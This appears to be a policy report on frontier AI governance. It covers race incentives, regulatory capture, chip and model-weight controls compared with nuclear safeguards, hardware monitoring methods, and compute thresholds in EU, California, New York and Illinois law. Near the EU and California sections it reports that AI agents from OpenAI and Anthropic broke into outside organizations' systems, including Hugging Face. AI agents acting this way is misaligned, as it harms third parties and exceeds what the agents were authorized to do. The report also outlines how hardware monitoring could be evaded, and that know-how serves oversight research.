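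CNAS recommends clearer liability laws, support for AI insurance, safety conditions in government purchasing, and compulsory disclosure of severe risks from models that companies use internally. Liability alone cannot solve the problem in the example, because the firm still has only $200 billion to lose. Compulsory insurance could help, since insurers would charge more for risky releases or require tests first. But some major insurers are excluding AI from general policies because they cannot estimate the risk.

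Internal use of models may be the most serious gap. Developers now use their best models to help build the next ones, and no customer inspects that work. CNAS warns that a company may invest less in safeguards for a model it never expects to release, even though the model could leak. Withholding a model from sale reduces some dangers, such as misuse by criminals, but not others.

### Calls for regulation and the charge of capture

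Amodei argued in September that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argued that researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the leaders of some of the largest rival companies soon supported a slowdown.

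In November, Amodei outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and broader control over the pace of development. The ideas met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

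Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often by raising costs for smaller rivals. Parts of Amodei's programme fit this description. A large developer can afford audits more easily than a new one can. A limit on the pace of progress could preserve the current ranking of companies, in which Anthropic is at or near the top. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which gives a leading company a reason to favour it. Competing firms that agree to slow down may also break antitrust law, which is meant to stop rivals from restricting supply together. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

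A speed limit on AI self-improvement fits the regulatory capture explanation badly, because it restrains the companies with the strongest models most and gives those behind them time to catch up. A firm seeking capture also needs friendly regulators, but Anthropic was in court with the Trump administration for much of 2026. The company warned investors in its share prospectus that its views on safety could provoke "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list risks liberally in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this one had already materialized.

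Quartz described an earlier Amodei essay, from January 2026, as partly a "positioning statement". The blogger Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejected the idea that Amodei was protecting a market position and saw a genuine sense of obligation. Both can be right, since the policies Anthropic considers safe are often ones it can afford. Anthropic's motive also does not determine whether a rule would work. Legislators can test a proposal for regulatory capture by asking whether it exempts small developers that pose little danger, whether it applies to Anthropic's own models, and whether someone outside the industry enforces it.

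### Rivalry, belief and curiosity

Distrust of a rival, rather than profit, was the original reason for the race. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to develop powerful AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They helped found OpenAI as a non-profit that year. CNAS notes that as late as 2019 Altman said OpenAI had no current plans to make revenue. The race model predicts that such distrust is enough to start a competition when enmity is high.

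Executives often cite China as the reason they cannot stop. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. This concern matters in debates about a national or worldwide pause, but it explains much less about when companies release individual models. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-4o after a hurried week of tests, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

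A sincere belief that a careful developer should lead is hard to distinguish from commercial ambition, because both require the company to raise money, sell products and stay at the frontier. Amodei argues that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Constantin reported that Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, sees a danger in "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". In the race model, a team that considers all the others reckless has high enmity and will cut its own precautions to beat them, so a developer's good intentions may worsen the race.

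Scientific ambition matters too. Robert Oppenheimer said of the hydrogen bomb that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about its use only afterwards. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, used to paraphrase this remark when people asked why he worked on technology that could be dangerous.

People started these companies out of ambition and belief, but investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into them because they expect rapid growth. A developer that falls behind may lose the computing power it needs to continue. Commercial incentives probably influenced the pace of frontier AI development more than the desire to build it. The evidence from 2023 to 2026 suggests that companies will accept moderate costs for safety but will weaken commitments that could force them to stop while rivals continue.

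### Recklessness without shareholders

Government programmes have also exposed the public to severe risks. In December 1949, operators at the US government's plutonium works at Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine over eastern Washington, in an experiment meant to help detect Soviet plants. Residents did not learn of it until 1986. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had by then signed a treaty banning biological weapons. Its officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

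A state enterprise with supply targets can face production pressure much like a company's. At Chernobyl in 1986, the controller of the regional grid postponed a test for about nine hours because Kyiv needed electricity, which left it to a less prepared night shift. The operators disabled safety systems to carry out the test on a reactor with a serious design flaw. Soviet nuclear officials had known about the flaw for years but had not properly warned the people running the plant.

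These cases show that recklessness does not require a profit motive, but because they were selected as notorious failures, they cannot show whether states are more or less careful than companies. All three programmes operated in secret, and no independent authority could stop them. In 1979 a privately owned reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It had a federal licence and, unlike Chernobyl, the strong containment building that American regulators required. About 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped.

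## Can chips and model weights be controlled as uranium and plutonium are?

Governments make nuclear weapons harder to build by controlling a few materials. They cannot easily restrict the data, algorithms or skilled people used to develop AI, so most proposals for physical control focus on chips.

### The case for controlling computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that four properties of AI chips make them practical to control.

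Large clusters of chips are detectable because a training cluster draws as much power as tens of thousands of American homes and needs a building the size of several football fields. In 2023, only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts. Chips are also excludable, meaning their holder can keep others from using them. Nobody can do this with a published algorithm, as the US government found when it tried to restrict RSA encryption in the 1970s.

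Officials can measure computing power by counting chips and checking their rated speed. The supply chain is also concentrated. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre processors.

Sastry and colleagues rated a trained model low on both detectability and quantifiability. A model is a file, and an inspector can learn little from its size about what it can do. They proposed controlling only industrial-scale computing, and they warned that a chip registry could help an oppressive government. One of them, Lennart Heim, had already described control through hardware as the best governance available, though not the best imaginable, according to CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*

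### From enriching uranium to training a model

Sastry and colleagues compare the production chains for enriched uranium and AI models. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or bomb material. Chipmakers turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that may or may not be capable enough to be dangerous. Both chains are slow, expensive and open to monitoring. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making them depend on a single company, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

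The match is loose, as they acknowledge in a footnote. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, because it carries out the training and is not transformed by it. A data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant, and the file of weights to the enriched uranium. This correction weakens the analogy considerably. Nuclear regulators license, weigh and guard the material itself, and control centrifuges as a further barrier. Weights are so hard to contain that AI regulators would have to rely mainly on controlling the hardware.

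| | Plutonium and enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A few specialized plants | A few chip factories | Any developer with a large enough cluster |
| Outward signs | Radiation | Power use and heat, when many run together | Almost none |
| Effect of theft on the owner | Less material | Fewer chips | Nothing missing |
| Cost of making another | High | High | Almost nothing |
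| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | Several years | Unlimited |
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | No agreed number | One copy |

Chips emit no radiation, so radiation detectors at ports cannot find them. Those detectors can also miss highly enriched uranium, which is only weakly radioactive and which a smuggler can shield. The larger difference is in inspections. An IAEA inspector can wipe a surface, collect a few particles of uranium and learn from their isotopes that someone enriched it, but a chip's appearance doesn't show whether it was once used to train a forbidden model or to forecast the weather.

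Chips and models also have many harmless uses. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. No similar distinction separates peaceful models from harmful ones, because a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The paper overstates how clear the nuclear distinction is, since France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for civilian reactors, and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But an inspector can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample, and nobody has a comparable measurement for models.

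### Copies of the weights

If a thief takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, the owner's next inventory may show the loss. Nuclear-style accounting cannot reveal the theft of model weights, because copying them leaves every file in place. Running the weights does not use them up either. Eight kilograms of plutonium might make one or two bombs, but one file can run on any number of machines.

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that in a little over two hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that an unauthorized transfer of files this large may be somewhat easier to notice. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one copy takes only a few, so Barnett argues that governments must act before training. Barnett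 works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier development.

A developer would also find it hard to prove that it had destroyed a dangerous model. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves intermediate versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. When South Africa disclosed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors could compare its remaining uranium with its production records. Uranium kept in a hidden bomb would have been missing from the remaining stock, but a developer could keep a hidden copy of a model without leaving any such shortfall.

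Publishing the weights gives up control permanently, because nobody can recall or repair the copies that other people have downloaded. Klyman and Piliero note that users can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply by training it a little more on dangerous data. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to such a release. Bomb designs are information too, but a country that obtains one still needs the nuclear material, whereas someone who downloads weights can skip the most expensive step, which is training the model.

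Anyone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them. A group with eight chips might serve a few users, but a service with thousands of users, or a state that wants thousands of AI agents working at once, needs thousands of chips. Controls on chips therefore limit the scale at which thieves can use stolen weights. They offer much less protection against a small group that needs one good answer about a virus.

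### How algorithmic progress weakens a fixed limit

Better methods and data let developers reach the same ability with less computing power each year, but estimates of the reduction vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimated a factor of 2 to 6 per year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16 to 60. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) was 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

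Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, achieves in practice. Then

chips needed = training compute ÷ (operations per second per chip × length of the run in seconds)

A run of 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, requires 100,000 chips. Three years of progress at a constant rate would reduce that number as follows.

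| Annual reduction | Total reduction in three years | Compute needed | Chips for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP | 12,500 |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 10^23 FLOP | 100 |
| 50 times | 125,000 times | 8 × 10^20 FLOP | 1 |

If a law allowed any training run below 10^26 FLOP, by the middle estimate a developer could match today's ability three years later with a thousandth of that computation. The government could lower the limit tenfold every year, but each cut would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under the rule. Smaller runs could also be hard to detect, since 100 chips fit in a small room.

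The table may exaggerate the problem, because some improvements help only large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern network with an older design. Epoch AI reports that the modern one was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, and that the trend implies a gain of over 20,000 times at 10^23. Most of that gain came from a new network architecture, the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If this pattern holds, developers with small clusters miss most of the benefit, and a cap on the largest runs would slow the measured progress. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

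Better data probably explains much of the rest. Developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. Distillation requires a large model that has already been trained, so a limit on frontier training would also limit developers who rely on distillation.

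### The missing significant quantity

The IAEA can keep using 8 kilograms of plutonium as a standard quantity because physics largely determines how much a bomb needs. AI has no agreed equivalent. Barnett writes that nobody knows how much untracked hardware would be too much, or can tell before training what abilities a model will have. Some laws use an amount of training compute instead, but algorithmic progress keeps changing what that amount can produce.

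Suppose regulators chose 100,000 chips as the unit whose loss a registry of five million chips must detect. The registry would have to account for 98% of the chips, which is realistic because chips have serial numbers and can be counted individually. If progress cut the unit to 100 chips, the registry could lose track of only 0.002% of them. Accountants at large plutonium plants have a similar problem, because a 1% measurement error can hide enough plutonium for a bomb, but the amount a bomb needs does not shrink every year.

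Regulators could instead define the danger by what a model can do. But developers can't test that directly until they have at least partly trained the model, and by then there are weights to steal. Barnett adds that test results are hard to translate into a level of risk.

### Which technical checks are ready?

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 methods for monitoring AI hardware, verifying claims about its use or enforcing limits. The ratings, published in April 2026, are based on one researcher's reading of the literature, not a survey of engineers. A method rated "near-term" needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The table covers the main methods.

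| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Ready | Miss chips that developers own, and work split between providers |
| Software that recognizes AI training from power and network patterns | Ready where the cloud company cooperates | Developers might disguise the work |
| Power and heat monitoring | Ready for finding large sites | Cannot tell training from other heavy computing |
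| Physical inspection | Ready | Needs many staff and is not continuous |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Depends on complete records of sales and resales |
| Location checks | Near-term | Someone might fake or relay the signals |
| Signed reports from the chip on the work it ran | Needs research for frontier training | Existing versions do not cover large clusters |
| Operation counters built into chips | Needs research | The owner can tamper with the chip |
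| Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research | Nobody has proved the methods secure |
| Remote off-switches | Need research | Tampering, and objections from importing countries |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | No prototype exists |

Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against attempts to disguise training. Developers could also split training into smaller runs. RAND researchers, whom Ansari cites, calculated that a developer could have divided the training of BLOOM, a language model that used 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, into 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP each. Cloud companies would have to share information to notice the split.

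Developers can also spread a single training run across distant sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, and in one run the machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Frontier models are far larger, and Ansari finds it unclear whether this method can keep pace with them. If it can, inspectors could no longer rely on finding a few enormous buildings. A government could already hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer built that way.

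### Checking where a chip is

A location check times a coded message between a chip and a server at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light,

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds is good evidence that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because a smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. This does not hold if someone has extracted the chip's secret key and answers on its behalf. A slow or missing reply proves little, because the owner may have smuggled the chip, switched it off or connected it badly.

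A study that Ansari cites estimated that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was more cautious. It concluded that such checks would have a significant but feasible cost and would generate useful leads, but that their shortcomings had received too little attention. It recommended following up suspicious results with physical inspections and having a certified third party run the servers, rather than companies with a conflict of interest.

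The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking rules in a pending bill "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, though he had nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

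But on 30 November Nvidia said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 processors and infers their location partly from signal delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). This makes Foster's account more credible, though Nvidia's own tool does not provide independent verification.

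### Building controls into the chip

Engineers have proposed chips that count their own operations and stop at an authorized limit, because a location check does not reveal what a chip is computing. One design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Space is therefore not the main obstacle. The chip's owner can attack it physically, and Ansari doubts that such small circuits can include adequate defences. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed case that erases its secrets if someone breaks in. Engineers could protect this processor better, but the design's security would depend on that one component, and nobody has published how much the guard processor would slow the chip.

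Ansari argues that these devices do not need to be impossible to defeat. Against companies and criminals, they need only make cheating cost more than compliance. A state with a specialized laboratory could probably alter individual chips, but not thousands one by one, and inspectors could look for traces of tampering. IAEA seals similarly show that someone has opened a container, though they do not prevent it. A state would pose a more serious threat by secretly weakening the design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run.

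Countries that import chips object to off-switches on political grounds, because a foreign government could use them to shut down the importers' data centres. The IAEA has no such power over reactors. Some researchers propose requiring several governments to agree before anyone can use an off-switch, but nobody has worked out the details.

Time may be a greater difficulty. Ansari cites estimates that built-in controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that enough of the new chips would replace old ones after 4 more years. Work that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. A few governments can impose such designs because chipmaking is concentrated, which Ansari expects to last until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, today's abilities will need about 300,000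 times less compute after five and a half years. Built-in controls could then help govern the most advanced AI of the 2030s, but they would come too late to contain the abilities AI had in 2026.

### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes the nuclear system as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere, and the commentary argues that AI has no such input. Smugglers already move chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equivalents.

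The commentary also argues that nuclear weapons have an all-or-nothing value that AI lacks. Even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI, like engines or electricity, becomes more valuable gradually as it improves, and there is no point at which a country "has" it. The commentary allows that a future superintelligence might change this.

The claim about inputs is too strong. Uranium ore is fairly common, but most countries lack the plants to enrich it. Factories for the most advanced chips are even scarcer. The largest training runs also still need more chips, despite better algorithms. Their compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Companies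 would be unlikely to spend this much if clever methods could replace hardware at the frontier.

The point about gradual value is sound, but it does not count against every control on chips. If each improvement adds a little, a measure that delays a rival or halves its supply of chips achieves part of its purpose, whereas a nuclear control that lets one bomb's worth of uranium through has largely failed. Gradual value is therefore a reason to expect chip controls to delay rivals rather than contain them. Sastry and colleagues similarly suggest that controls on compute may influence when an ability spreads, not whether it does.

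Some dangers are less gradual. One model might be of little use to an amateur trying to make a pathogen, while its successor gives enough help to succeed. A single leak of the successor's weights could then do lasting harm, as could a single diverted batch of plutonium. Although the dangers are similar, the methods used to control nuclear materials are poorly suited to model weights, which are digital files rather than physical material.

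The delay that chip controls cause depends mostly on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving 10 times a year, Epoch AI's middle estimate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would reach the same ability two years later. At 2 times a year the delay would be almost seven years, and at 50 times about 14 months.

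## What do compute thresholds measure, and what duties do they trigger?

AI has no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium. Legislators in Europe and the United States chose to define which models their laws cover by training compute, which engineers already calculated when planning a run. The European Union applies special rules to models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. California applies its rules above 10^26 FLOP, and New York and Illinois will do the same from 2027. Developers of models above these thresholds must meet reporting, planning or disclosure requirements, but none of these laws requires them to get permission before training or releasing a model.

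### Counting operations

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and tokens are words or fragments of words in the training text. For each token, the program does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters.

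Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The table compares this hypothetical model and a larger one with two real models.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Lines crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, smaller | 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | EU |
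| Invented, larger | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | EU and all three states |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | EU |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | None |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so only those 37 billion enter the formula. This design is one reason a model's size is a poor guide to its training compute.

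A developer can also calculate the total from its hardware. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 32,000 chips for that long. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million. Reaching the EU's threshold takes a tenth of the chips and money, so it is feasible for many more companies.

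### The American reporting rule of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first major use of the 10^26 threshold. It relied on the Defense Production Act and had no revenue test. A company training, or intending to train, a model above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department what it planned, who held the weights, how it protected them, and how the model performed in safety tests. Wilful violations of the Act can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

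The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Evo 2, a DNA model from 2025 with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens, took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the same formula. It would have been well above that threshold, but it is below those of the EU and the three states, which have no separate threshold for biological models.

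Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the location and computing power of those clusters. The cut-off was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips. This requirement was the part of the order closest to nuclear accounting, because the government would have known where the largest concentrations of hardware were, whatever their owners used them for.

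In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

### The European presumption

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan large runs in advance, they may have to do this before training begins.

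The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include its abilities and number of users, and must publish a list of the models it classifies this way. The threshold therefore determines who has the burden of proof, not whether a model is dangerous.

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarize their training data. For systemic-risk models, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires developers to test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Act applies these duties regardless of a developer's revenue.

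The duties began in August 2025, though developers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can examine a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Developers still do not need the Commission's approval before selling a model.

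The Commission's AI Office began enforcement by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests after their AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient.

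These cases may expose a gap in the law. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue this exemption puts the incidents outside the Act. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, because they treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. If the lawyers are right, a developer could cross the compute threshold and still have few duties under EU law for what its model does inside the laboratory.

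### Three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its threshold of 10^26 operations includes compute from the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Some duties apply to every developer above the threshold, but the heavier ones apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

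A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company handles catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

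Only large developers face penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much revenue every 16 minutes or so, on average, in the first half of 2026. A European fine of 3% of its revenue for those six months would be $489 million.

New York and Illinois adopted the same compute threshold and revenue test as California. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider the similarity between the California and New York laws more important than their differences.

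| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended in 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Revenue test for the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
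| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law has no such ban. The state also dropped an audit requirement after negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

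Illinois restored the audit requirement, so from 2028 large developers must hire auditors who understand frontier models and have no financial conflict of interest. The developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains.

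The auditors will check whether a company complies with the law and its own framework, but not whether the framework is strict enough. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes a company disclose its risks and leaves investors to judge them. California's law, SB 53, lets a company rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and did not prevent the change.

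The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and favours starting with compulsory disclosure, because detailed rules would soon be out of date. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) also describes California's law as a first step. Governments that regulate too early may entrench bad rules, and those that wait may leave people exposed, so the law makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use to shape later policies.

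That purpose depends on hearing about the right events, and California's law did not cover an important one, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because most of the law's categories of critical incident require death or injury, and the attack hurt nobody. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

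In an earlier dispute, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The law gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks, since vague commitments are harder to break.

### How many models cross each line?

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might have been. The number is certainly higher now. The first model it placed above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projects around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range from about 10 to 80.

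Outsiders cannot count more precisely because many developers do not publish their models' training compute. Epoch AI often has to infer it from test scores. When tested on models with known compute, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates 6.4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. If that is too low by the same factor, the true value is 1.4 × 10^26, above the states' line. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26, though developers have probably exceeded that since without disclosing it.

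*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that both groups will grow, to between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Unless governments raise the thresholds, rules meant for a few exceptional models will apply to a large part of the industry.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Among models built at about the same time by similar methods, those with more training compute are usually more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. The relationship is loose even within a single year. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

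Compute is also a poor guide to a model's safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that California's threshold did not cover DeepSeek's latest models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body, had tested those models and found them far easier to hijack and to talk out of their restrictions than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Several technical developments have further weakened the link between training compute and capability. Reasoning models improve their answers by writing out long chains of intermediate steps, which takes computation when someone uses the model. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 200-billion-parameter model performs about 4 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and about 4 × 10^17 to write a million. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one cannot,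 but the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards successful attempts at a task, counts towards compute thresholds, but it can greatly improve a model's abilities with relatively little computation. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning alone raised the score of an experimental model built on DeepSeek-V3 from 15.6% to 71% on a mathematics competition. Training DeepSeek-V3 had used about a third of the computation set by the EU's threshold, and the extra training did not bring the total close to it.

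Distillation has a similar effect. A trillion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to write a trillion tokens. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on that text takes another 1.8 × 10^23. The EU's preamble counts computation spent on producing artificial training data, but the total is still less than a quarter of 10^25 FLOP. The small model would not match the large one overall, but it might acquire the particular skill that worried regulators.

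Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold less effective by reducing the compute needed for a given ability. At Epoch AI's middle estimate, an ability that takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP today would take less than even the EU's threshold in a little over a year.

Despite these faults, compute has practical advantages for a legislator. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, so a duty can take effect early enough for the developer to prepare. The figure is also hard to dispute, because it depends on the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, and regulators can check it against a cloud company's bills. The calculation takes little effort, and most universities and small companies have no further paperwork because they fall below the threshold.

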